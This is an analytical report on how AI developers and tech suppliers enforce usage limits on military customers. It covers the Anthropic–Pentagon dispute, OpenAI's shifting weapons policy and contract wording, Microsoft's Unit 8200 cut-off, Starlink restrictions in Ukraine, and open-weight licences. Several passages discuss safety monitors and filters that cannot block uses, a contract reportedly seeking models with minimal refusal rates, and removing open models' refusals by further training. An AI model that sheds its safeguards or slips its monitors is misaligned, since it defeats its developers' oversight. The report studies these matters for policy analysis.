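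Anthropic may not have been able to detect a breach. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Amodei's answer about Minab is what one would expect from a developer in that position.

Palantir's role made this harder. The Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to the usage policy, and Michael's memo refers to Anthropic's terms with "our Prime contractor". If officers had used Claude inside Maven for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic's first legal claim would probably have been against Palantir. Palantir would then have had to confront its most important kind of customer on behalf of a supplier it could replace. An integrator in that position has little reason to look for violations or report them.

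The developer can still ask the integrator how its model is being used, and Anthropic apparently did. Michael then treated the question as evidence against the company, writing that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, although Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Suppliers that want to keep their government contracts may therefore decide not to ask, and a usage policy that nobody checks has little effect.

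If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, a developer that makes its limits more effective by training them into a model will also look more like a supply chain risk. Trained limits are the only ones that work without the customer's cooperation, and the majority counted them as manipulation. Limits that exist only in a contract depend on the customer to obey them and on someone else to notice if it doesn't.

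Withdrawal was the only means of enforcement that Anthropic fully controlled, and it was slow. Anthropic could refuse new terms and decline to train new versions of Claude, but it could not switch off the copies the Pentagon already had. Hegseth's order also required the company to keep supplying the department during the transition, which coincided with a war.

Refusing cost Anthropic much more than the lost contract. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic told the courts the label had put hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars of business at risk. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised defence contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A private customer that disliked a usage policy could leave,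 but it could not pressure the supplier's other customers to leave as well.

Anthropic kept its own model out of the two uses it refused, at least in the Pentagon's systems. Whether it kept AI out of those uses depends on the companies that replaced it. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

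## OpenAI's weapons rule and its Pentagon contract

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy would have forbidden such an agreement. It banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI has since rewritten its rules for armed forces several times.

| Date | Wording | What it newly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | Ban on harming people, with "develop or use weapons" as an example. No mention of the military | Military work without weapons, such as cyber defence, translation and paperwork |
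| 24 October 2024 | Same ban, plus an internal review of each national security use | Nothing on paper, though OpenAI now named logistics as work it might do |
| 29 October 2025 | No "weapons development, procurement, or use", conventional weapons included | Nothing. The wording became broader |
| 27 February 2026 | Contract for the Pentagon's classified networks: "all lawful purposes", with a few limits | For the Pentagon, most lawful uses, targeting included |
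| 8 July 2026 | Principles for government partners | Targeting for any approved partner, after closer review |
| 20 November 2026 | Weapons ban stays, but OpenAI may exempt a partner case by case | Exceptions become part of the public policy |

OpenAI therefore tightened its weapons rule for the public while loosening the one for the Pentagon. Someone who reads only the list of forbidden uses would conclude that OpenAI has moved further from weapons since 2024.

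The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had deleted the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy without announcing it. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as security tools it planned with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI told Army Technology that it had not been clear whether such projects were allowed under the old "military" wording.

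That explanation is partly fair, because the old policy named military use as an example of physical danger and, as with Meta's licence, a reader could not tell whether it covered harmless work for an army. But OpenAI could have solved this by exempting cyber defence. Instead, it deleted the reference to military use, which allowed everything an army does short of developing or using weapons, though Felix would not say whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use. Suchman told The Intercept that the change left room to support "operational infrastructures" as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense.

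The old ban had also been weaker than it looked. After a US intelligence official mentioned ChatGPT, The Intercept (2023) asked OpenAI how it would enforce the ban, and a spokesperson declined to answer. According to TechRadar, OpenAI employees later revealed that the Pentagon had used the company's models in 2023 through Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology. So some of the uses OpenAI allowed in January 2024 had probably already begun.

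### Anduril and the word "defensive"

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence company whose products include armed drones, to develop AI for stopping hostile drones. According to NextGen Defense, a spokesperson said the partnership fitted the usage policy because the systems would defend against unmanned aerial threats.

The policy contained no exception for defence. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2024) had summarised it as forbidding anyone to use its technology to "harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". A drone is property, and a system that shoots it down is a weapon. To reconcile the partnership with the policy, OpenAI had to either assume an unwritten exception for defence or treat a model that helps an operator decide as separate from the interceptor that fires.

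An exception for defence is easy to sympathise with, because nobody is aboard the target and destroying it may save the people it was about to hit. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms*, citing the Washington Post, reports that OpenAI's employees still questioned whether the technology could permanently stay defensive. Management answered that the collaboration covered only defensive systems.

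The employees had good reason to ask. Software that picks a drone out of sensor data, follows it and ranks it by threat performs the first four steps of the kill chain, and little in those steps is specific to unmanned targets. If the software traces the drone back to its launch point, it also locates the crew. An army may use the same defences to protect its own advance. By July 2026 OpenAI had rejected the distinction between offence and defence as a boundary for its government work, so it would now have to justify the Anduril partnership on other grounds, such as how much the system leaves to human judgment.

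### The drone swarm trial

In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million competition for software that turns spoken commands into instructions for a swarm of drones. According to The Decoder, the competition has five phases over six months, starting with software development. The later phases include acquiring targets and eventually engaging them.

OpenAI joined the bids of two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected for a drone swarm trial. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), people familiar with the plans said that its technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority. DroneDJ (2026) describes this as the "mission control" element of a bid led by Applied Intuition. OpenAI's spokesperson said that any use of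 its open-source models in the trial would have to comply with its usage policy.

Whether OpenAI complied with its weapons rule depends on whether the translator counts as a separate component or as part of the weapon. The argument for calling it a separate component is that the commander has already made the decision when the model starts work. Radios and keyboards carry orders too, and nobody accuses their makers of developing weapons. Several defence officials who worried about generative AI in weapons told Bloomberg that it should only translate commands, not control the drones' behaviour.

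The comparison's weakness is that a radio transmits the words unchanged, while a language model interprets them. If a commander orders the swarm to hit the truck by the bridge and there are two trucks, the model's instruction determines which one the drones attack, unless the software asks for clarification. Spoken orders leave out a lot, and whatever the model fills in is a small decision about the use of force. A defence official said at the launch that the interaction between people and machines would directly affect how lethal the systems are. The general-purpose model has many other uses, but the purpose of the version in the swarm is to command the drones.

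Shoker says that OpenAI's policy allows both readings. The text in force at the time fits the second one better, since it banned the "use" of weapons as well as their development, and a commander who orders an attack through the model is using a weapon. The component reading would be more convincing if the software repeated each instruction to the commander and waited for confirmation. That would catch an error such as targeting the wrong truck, but it would also slow the swarm down.

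It is also unclear which policy the spokesperson meant. Under the one attached to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, users need only comply with applicable law, so that policy does not rule out lawful weapons. Because OpenAI does not run the model for its users, it would have had trouble noticing if a contractor had also let the model choose routes or targets.

Other companies set different limits. SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working on the whole project. Google withdrew after its proposal had been successful, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) found that Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. Anthropic objected to weapons without a person in charge, and a person gives the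 swarm its orders, so the proposal was at least partly consistent with its position.

In November the Pentagon announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles and that apparently came out of the same contest. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department wants the software so it can use cheap, expendable drones in large numbers.

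### What the promise not to "direct" weapons covers

OpenAI signed its contract for classified networks on 27 February 2026 and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and no high-stakes automated decisions.

The weapons clause is narrower than the red line because its wording limits the ban in several ways. It lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes" and prohibits using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

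| Words in the clause | What they leave outside the ban |
|---|---|
| "independently" | A model that steers or coordinates weapons while a person supervises |
| "direct" | A model that finds or ranks targets, or translates orders, for a weapon that other software steers |
| "autonomous weapons" | A model that proposes targets for weapons that people fire |
| "requires human control" | Even a fully autonomous weapon, if no rule requires human control of it |

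The last condition matters most, because Directive 3000.09, the main Pentagon rule, does not require a person to approve each use of force, as The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out. The clause therefore probably would not forbid an OpenAI model from directing a weapon that chooses its own targets.

Shoker inferred from the word "direct" that OpenAI would accept its models as part of an autonomous weapon system and look for a permitted role within it. The drone swarm translator would be one such role. The Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI also name "autonomous systems" as an area in which the companies would refine their models, according to contracts obtained by The Intercept. The term covers unarmed vehicles too, so its use does not prove that anyone planned a weapon.

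OpenAI also said that the contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that those standards would still bind the Pentagon even if it later relaxed them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published contract text does not fix the law at a certain date. American courts ordinarily judge an act under the law in force when it happens. In United States v. Winstar, a 1996 case about savings banks, the Supreme Court read a clause on complying with "all applicable statutes" as a duty to obey future laws as they arose. Parties can write a freezing clause to fix the law at a certain date, but the published text contains none. Charlie Bullock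 of LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that the only real restriction beyond obeying the law is obeying Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

Some of their precedents give weaker support than they seem to. In a 1911 case, the Supreme Court let a railway stop honouring lifetime free passes because Congress had since banned them. The case shows that a new prohibition overrides an old contract. OpenAI would have the reverse problem if the Pentagon loosened its rules. The ruling doesn't stop a government from promising a supplier more restraint than the law requires, and the Pentagon had worked under such limits from Anthropic before it demanded their removal.

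Critics have a stronger argument about the contract's drafting. OpenAI can point out that the contract cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and the blogger thezvi concedes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that this might bind the contract to that version. But the date appears in the sentence about testing weapons before deployment, not in the condition about human control, and even the 2023 version would permit autonomous weapons.

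After a public backlash, the two sides agreed on additional language, which OpenAI published on 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that nobody had formally signed it. The additions bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and from deliberately tracking them with data it buys from companies. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement.

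A former Pentagon official called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card" in an interview with The Intercept (2026). Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, did not believe that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies. Carson thought the ban on bought data would be a real improvement if officials applied it in good faith, because current law lets them analyse such data. The published additions did not change the weapons clause.

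### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI relies on technical and staffing safeguards as well as the wording. It says that its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. It keeps control of its safety stack, the filters and monitors around its models, and can update it to check that the Pentagon respects the red lines. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. On this basis, OpenAI claimed to have more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's.

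Part of that claim is plausible. Anthropic could not see the risk scores from the monitor on its government models, so a supplier that runs its own monitoring on a classified network would have gained something important.

The argument from cloud deployment is weaker. The Decoder notes that a drone could send its camera images to a server and receive a target in return, with no human involved. Jamming and poor bandwidth would make this unreliable for small drones near a front line, but they would matter much less for software at a headquarters that assigns targets to long-range weapons. OpenAI's open-weight models can also run without any connection.

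Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "not looking for loopholes". Mulligan argued that critics who expect the government to twist laws and contracts should not believe that Anthropic's explicit bans would have held either. That is right about a government acting in bad faith, but most contract disputes begin when an official reads an unclear term in the way that suits the task at hand. A plain ban gives that official less room than "all lawful purposes" followed by exceptions.

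### What the contract can enforce

In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, writes that the consequences of the government breaking such terms depend first on the type of agreement. OpenAI did not name the type when it announced the deal.

Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which lets the government order changes or end the contract for its own convenience, and in return gives suppliers some protections. One of these is the Contract Disputes Act, which lets a supplier pursue a claim, usually for money, but normally requires it to keep working in the meantime. A supplier that objected to a military strike would therefore receive, at most, a payment long after the strike.

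Press reports suggest that the AI deals are instead Other Transaction agreements, a more flexible form that the Pentagon uses for prototypes. OpenAI's is probably one too, because it grew out of the same round of prototype awards in which Anthropic received such an agreement. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover these agreements. The parties can negotiate similar procedures or different ones, but if they don't, the supplier may have no clear way to bring a complaint. Tillipman adds that a model inside an integrator's product may fall under a separate commercial agreement, so the developer's own contract with the Pentagon may not determine how soldiers use the model.

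The limits need interpreting under either type of agreement. Anthropic asked for prohibitions in its own words, whereas OpenAI tied its limits to laws and Pentagon policies. The Pentagon applies those laws and policies every day, so it interprets the limits first, and often no one else does at the moment of use. OpenAI may agree with the Pentagon's reading today, but if that reading changes, the company can only dispute it afterwards, in a process that may take months or years.

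OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated it. Tillipman objects that termination would cut off the whole technology, would come after the forbidden use and may not be possible in a war. According to the Washington Post, officials were prepared to use government powers to keep Claude until they had a replacement.

She therefore considers the safety stack the most meaningful protection on paper, because a filter can stop a use before it happens. But the contract allows all lawful uses, and the published text does not specify what happens when the filter blocks a lawful one. Hegseth's January memo asks for models without supplier constraints on lawful military work, so the Pentagon would almost certainly prefer that the filter not block such uses. thezvi reports that both sides in the Anthropic talks cared about the all-lawful-uses wording because they believed it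 would make refusing a lawful use illegal, though he does not vouch for that view.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to accept them "even if our safety stack annoys them". He did not describe the safety stack as something the Pentagon must obey, and he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If he is right, the safety stack, OpenAI's strongest safeguard, lasts only while its models are better than those of a less strict rival.

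### The disputed clause on refusals

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that refuses less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (8 September 2026) describes a contract document that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The document, version P00003 of the agreement, lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines these as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, shows that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same number.

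OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer who represents the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would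 follow, but gave no date. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss finally said the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

Bliss's statement would be true even if a version the two sides have since replaced had contained the phrase. OpenAI's broader denial would be false in that case. The signed P00003 would settle the matter, but neither side had produced it when The Intercept published its report.

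Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean fewer mistaken refusals. The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritise targets for airstrikes, and ChatGPT declined. A targeting cell could not work with a model that did the same, so any supplier that permits targeting has to relax its model's refusals somewhat. How far OpenAI has relaxed them is not public. The contract it signed on 27 February has a section under the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government blacked out all of its text.

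## Microsoft and SpaceX, two suppliers that cut off users

No Pentagon AI supplier is publicly known to have cut off the department for breaking a rule. Two companies have cut off military users elsewhere, but neither acted on a rule against killing. Microsoft disabled cloud services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry in September 2025, and SpaceX blocked Russian troops in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service, in early 2026.

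### Microsoft and the intercepted phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026) puts the volume at millions of calls a day. The arrangement had run in secret for years, according to the Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*.

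Three months earlier, in May, Microsoft (2025) had announced that, after interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI technology "to target or harm people" in Gaza. It confirmed that it supplied the ministry with software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation.

The August reports raised a different issue, because Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith gave surveillance as the only reason and did not mention targeting or deaths.

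Microsoft's reviewers did not open the ministry's files because the company had promised its customers privacy. They read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services. This supported parts of the Guardian's account. A storage bill shows how much data a customer keeps and where, but not whether the data are phone calls. Microsoft probably relied on the journalists for the rest, and Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which was based partly on sources with information that the company could not access.

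Microsoft disabled only the specified subscriptions and kept most of its business with the ministry. Its cybersecurity work for Israel also continued. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) published a letter in which several rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

The cut-off also took seven weeks, while Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not comment. Microsoft enforced its rule on its own servers, but there is no sign that this ended the surveillance.

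Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* reports that the law firm Covington & Burling confirmed the interim findings, and that nobody examined the contents of the military's data. The published report also left out staff departures at Microsoft Israel. EFF, a digital rights group, had pointed to reports that the company fired the head of its Israeli business and objected that outsiders had to guess at the connection.

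Microsoft promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts and more ways for employees to raise concerns anonymously. It will also periodically review whether customers comply with its acceptable use policy, especially in conflict zones, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*. These reviews are the most useful change, since Microsoft had learned of the phone calls from a newspaper. But unless it changes its privacy rule, reviewers will presumably still have to rely on business records.

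The cut-off may have harmed an unrelated criminal case. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, it is complicating the American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The case against him includes six recordings, and he has asked the court to halt their authentication.

### Starlink's terms on weapons

Starlink customers connect through a terminal, a small dish antenna that communicates with SpaceX's satellites. In its 2025 terms for American customers, Starlink describes its service as neither designed nor meant for "offensive or defensive weaponry". That wording does not quite forbid anything. In the same clause, which covers export controls, Starlink warns that modifying a terminal for military use may turn it into a product that needs a government licence. SpaceX may end the agreement with a customer who modifies one.

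Other terms are clearer. Customers may not put a terminal on any aircraft without SpaceX's written consent, and may use the service only at the location on their order or another SpaceX has authorised. SpaceX may suspend service without notice if a customer breaks the terms or a government agency requests the suspension.

SpaceX took a similar position on Ukraine, where it had donated thousands of Starlink terminals after Russia's invasion. In February 2023 the company said that Starlink was "never meant to be weaponized", according to a fact-checking note by Twitter users that cites Reuters and is archived in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023). Like Google's description of its Maven software, the statement was about design, and it did not determine how soldiers would use the terminals. That same year Ukraine's armed forces began using the service to steer long-range air and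 sea drones, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026).

### Limits on location, speed and terminals

SpaceX has restricted the service in the war by refusing it in some areas and by disconnecting terminals that move too fast or are not on an approved list.

SpaceX's oldest limits are based on location. Starlink needs a terminal's approximate location to serve it, so SpaceX can block service to everyone in an area. SpaceX does not offer Starlink in Russia, and a Ukrainian drone that depends on it loses its link after crossing the border. Ukrainian units also reportedly lost their connection during the 2024 incursion into Russia's Kursk region. Meduza reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had coverage in Crimea disabled to prevent an attack on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Musk has said that coverage there was never on and that he refused a request to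 activate it. In both accounts, Musk decided whether the attack could use the network.

SpaceX has also used terminals' locations to act against other misuse. In Myanmar, it disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres, according to a company statement that a Starlink reseller reproduced.

In occupied Ukraine, however, location did little to distinguish the two sides, because Russian and Ukrainian troops were using the same service in the same area. Russian units had obtained terminals through third countries and registered them to front men (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Shutting off service along the front line would have hurt Ukraine more than Russia. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said in February 2024 that a shutoff would be "catastrophic" for his country's drone operations.

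Russia then began putting the terminals on drones. In autumn 2025 Rubicon, a specialised Russian unit, fitted cheap Molniya-2 drones with Starlink antennas and extra batteries, which let operators hunt vehicles 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines. Russian forces used them to strike trains and the main supply road to the Donbas. Ukraine could jam many drones, but these were much harder to stop because their video and commands travelled by satellite.

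Fedorov, by then defence minister, said on 29 January 2026 that his team had contacted SpaceX. A speed limit was in force by 31 January, and Musk confirmed the new restrictions on 1 February. Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* gives the limit as 75 km/h, while Meduza reports that a terminal restarted if it moved faster than 90 km/h for two minutes. During the restart, the operator loses the video and the controls. SpaceX could introduce the limit quickly, probably because it already sells airlines and aircraft owners Starlink plans capped at 300 or 450 miles an hour.

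A speed limit affects fixed-wing strike drones, which fly fast to cover long distances. It does not affect most small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target by video, because they usually fly more slowly (DroneXL, 2026). A strike drone could in principle fly below the limit, but at 75 km/h it would need more than an hour to reach a target 80 kilometres away and would be easier to shoot down on the way. The limit also affects anyone who uses a terminal in a car on an open road.

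The speed limit was an emergency measure. In Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*, ministry adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that a properly designed solution would replace it. On 2 February Fedorov announced a "white list" of approved terminals.

1. The owner registers the terminal with the Ukrainian authorities. People with one terminal can do so online.
2. Anyone with several terminals must register them in person at a government office, so that a collaborator cannot sign up a batch for Russian troops from a distance.
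3. SpaceX disconnects terminals in Ukraine that are not on the list.
4. SpaceX can remove the speed limit for terminals that belong to Ukrainian brigades.

By 4 February pro-war Russian bloggers were reporting that their troops had lost access. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* found that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines. *‘Don't believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander who said his unit could now intercept Russian drone pilots' communications because the pilots had to pass on information by radio. He expected Russia to expand its own alternatives in time.

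| Means | What it catches | What it misses | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location limit | Any terminal in a closed area | Enemy terminals in an area that stays open | Ukrainian units lose service when they cross into a closed area |
| Speed limit | Fast strike drones | Slow drones, and terminals in trenches and command posts | Fast interceptor and reconnaissance drones, and vehicles on open roads |
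| List of approved terminals | Smuggled and unregistered terminals | A terminal that a front man manages to register | Registration, faults when reconnecting, and soldiers' fear that the state would seize terminals they had bought |

None of these measures affects drones that use another network. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* describes 4G modems and stolen SIM cards as a gap that nobody was closing.

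In early 2026, SpaceX enforced a rule about who could use Starlink, not its position that Starlink is not for weapons. Russian soldiers had never had permission to use the network. Ukraine's armed forces kept their terminals, and once a brigade was on the list, its drones could fly faster than the speed limit for other users.

### Starshield, and who controls the limits

SpaceX also sells Starshield, a service for governments and armed forces that runs on the Starlink satellites. The Pentagon is its biggest customer. Ukraine's access became public in December 2024, and Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that the current contract lasts until April 2027 and that Germany pays for it. Ukrainian military terminals use special accounts that are exempt from the commercial speed limit.

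A drone can therefore carry an ordinary Starlink terminal and still use the military service, because the account determines which limits apply. This is a clear case of reclassification. The commercial terms describe a product not intended for weapons, but changing the account connects the same antenna to a service that armies buy for military operations.

The account also determines who sets the limits. On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian drones began losing their Starshield links without warning, and several missions failed. Most reports put the speed limit at about 160 km/h, but some units lost the link at 72 or 75 km/h. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the limit started high, fell the next day and then rose again, whereas Militarnyi reports the lower figures from the beginning.

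Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). A senior American official replied that the president had never made such a request, which leaves open whether someone else in the White House did. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so the military or the president decides on any limits. At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Limiting Starshield was a strange way to do that, since Starlink already does not work for Ukrainian forces in Russia, where the refineries are.

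Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) recorded on 24 October that the links were stable again above 400 km/h. Zoria (2026) reports in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* that the cap had returned by 12 November. In *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, Myronyshena (2026) cites a senior member of Ukraine's military as saying that by late November the cap applied only over Russian-occupied territory. Another military source said that some strike missions had lost very large numbers of drones and that commanders had cancelled others.

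In October the speed cap also slowed the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against incoming Russian attack drones. A speed limit applies equally to a drone carrying explosives to a depot and one protecting a power station.

Nobody named a usage rule that Ukraine had broken, so this was not enforcement of an acceptable use policy. But the method was the same one SpaceX had used against Russia eight months before. Any supplier that can switch off a forbidden use can also switch off a permitted one, on its own or on a government's orders, and Germany's payments did not protect Ukraine from that.

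### What made enforcement possible

| | Microsoft, September 2025 | SpaceX, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applied | No mass surveillance of civilians | Only authorised users |
| Sign of misuse | Storage and AI use in company records, matching press reports | Speed, and absence from the approved list |
| Who raised the alarm | Journalists | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
| Who lost service | One unit of a continuing customer | Troops who were never authorised |
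| What the users did next | Moved the data, reportedly with plans to use Amazon | Turned to radio and other networks |

Microsoft ran its service on its own servers and SpaceX on its own satellites, so each could cut off users without their cooperation. Neither could have done this with software installed on the customer's own machines, and Anthropic was in that position once Claude was running on Pentagon systems.

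Both companies could also check for a sign of misuse without reading anyone's messages, although outsiders had to tell them what to look for. SpaceX took a long time to act decisively. Russian troops had smuggled terminals since at least 2023, but the company did so only after Russia put them on drones and Ukraine asked for help. By then, Ukraine had good evidence from terminals it found in drones it had shot down.

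SpaceX and Microsoft also lost little business by cutting off these users. SpaceX lost some subscriptions that front men had paid for. A Russian television host talked of strikes on its factories and satellites, but Russia had no contract to cancel. Microsoft gave up a few subscriptions and kept the rest of its business with the ministry. It also faced pressure to restrict the ministry's use. The New Arab reports that a dozen Microsoft employees had been fired or arrested after protests over Israel. Anthropic, by contrast, faced a government that could exclude it from military work and press its other customers to leave. That government is also SpaceX's biggest military customer, and there is no public sign that SpaceX resisted when it ordered the company to slow Starshield.

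Rights groups might reasonably object that a rule protects few people if a company enforces it only against users whose business it can afford to lose. Still, Microsoft's action shows that a supplier can enforce a rule against one part of a government without ending the whole relationship, which none of the Pentagon's AI suppliers has managed.

A rule against lethal use would have left both companies with much less they could check. Microsoft would have had to learn whether an analyst used a stored call to choose a target, and whether a strike followed. In its May review, Microsoft looked for evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people and found none. The journalists' reporting in August partly explains why the two reviews differed, but even then Microsoft acted only on surveillance.

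SpaceX could see a terminal's position and speed, but not what the drone was carrying. According to the news article *Russian drones use Starlink*, Russian units put terminals on both strike and reconnaissance versions of their drones. A speed limit applies equally to both, and a slow FPV drone can kill someone while staying under the limit.

The speed limit stopped many attacks, and a terminal flying at 150 km/h near the front is almost certainly on a military drone. A defender of lethality rules could argue from this that a rough sign is good enough. But Ukraine could accept the errors because the approved list restored service to its own brigades. A ban on all lethal use would have had to apply to both armies, and SpaceX would have needed some other way to tell an interceptor from a strike drone.

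Mass surveillance is easier to notice because storing millions of calls a day takes a lot of space, which the customer pays for. Translating one intercepted call for a targeting cell would add almost nothing to the bill.

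## Open-weight models used by armed forces

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't cut off users as Microsoft and SpaceX did, because every user has a complete copy. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, fits on a high-end home graphics card and needs no network connection, according to Meta's download page, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*.

Most of the other controls are lost too. Filters and monitors run on the provider's servers, so they don't come with the download. Trained refusals do, and Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave a larger model, Muse Spark Open, extra safety training before publishing its weights. But users can remove an open-weight model's refusals by training it further, which Chae and colleagues list among the risks they want developers to disclose. The remaining control is the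 licence, which works only if users obey it or the developer can act when they don't.

### Finding, proving and punishing a breach

The developer first has to find the breach. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see what people type into a downloaded Llama model, or what the model answers, unless they publish it or send it to Meta. Meta therefore depends on other people to notice violations, and its policies give an email address for reporting them. That is good enough for some terms, such as the licence's requirement that any service with more than 700 million users get separate permission from Meta, because a service that large would be noticed. A military intelligence office can keep its use of the model secret.

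The developer then has to prove that the user's system came from its model and that the user was bound by the terms. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes the usage policy part of the contract, which is stronger than linking to a policy. But people modify and repost models, and the license can be left out, so someone who downloads a modified copy may never have seen Meta's terms. In principle, a developer could enforce copyright against that person without any agreement, but Chae and colleagues think courts are less likely to protect model weights than source code, because copyright requires a human author.

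Even a developer that can prove a breach has weak remedies. Meta gives Llama away, so it would struggle to show that a breach had cost it money. It can end the licence, and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* then requires the user to delete the model, but Meta can't check whether the user has done so. Losing the licence could hurt a company that sells products built on Llama, since its customers may not want unlicensed software, but it would matter very little to a foreign army.

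### ChatBIT

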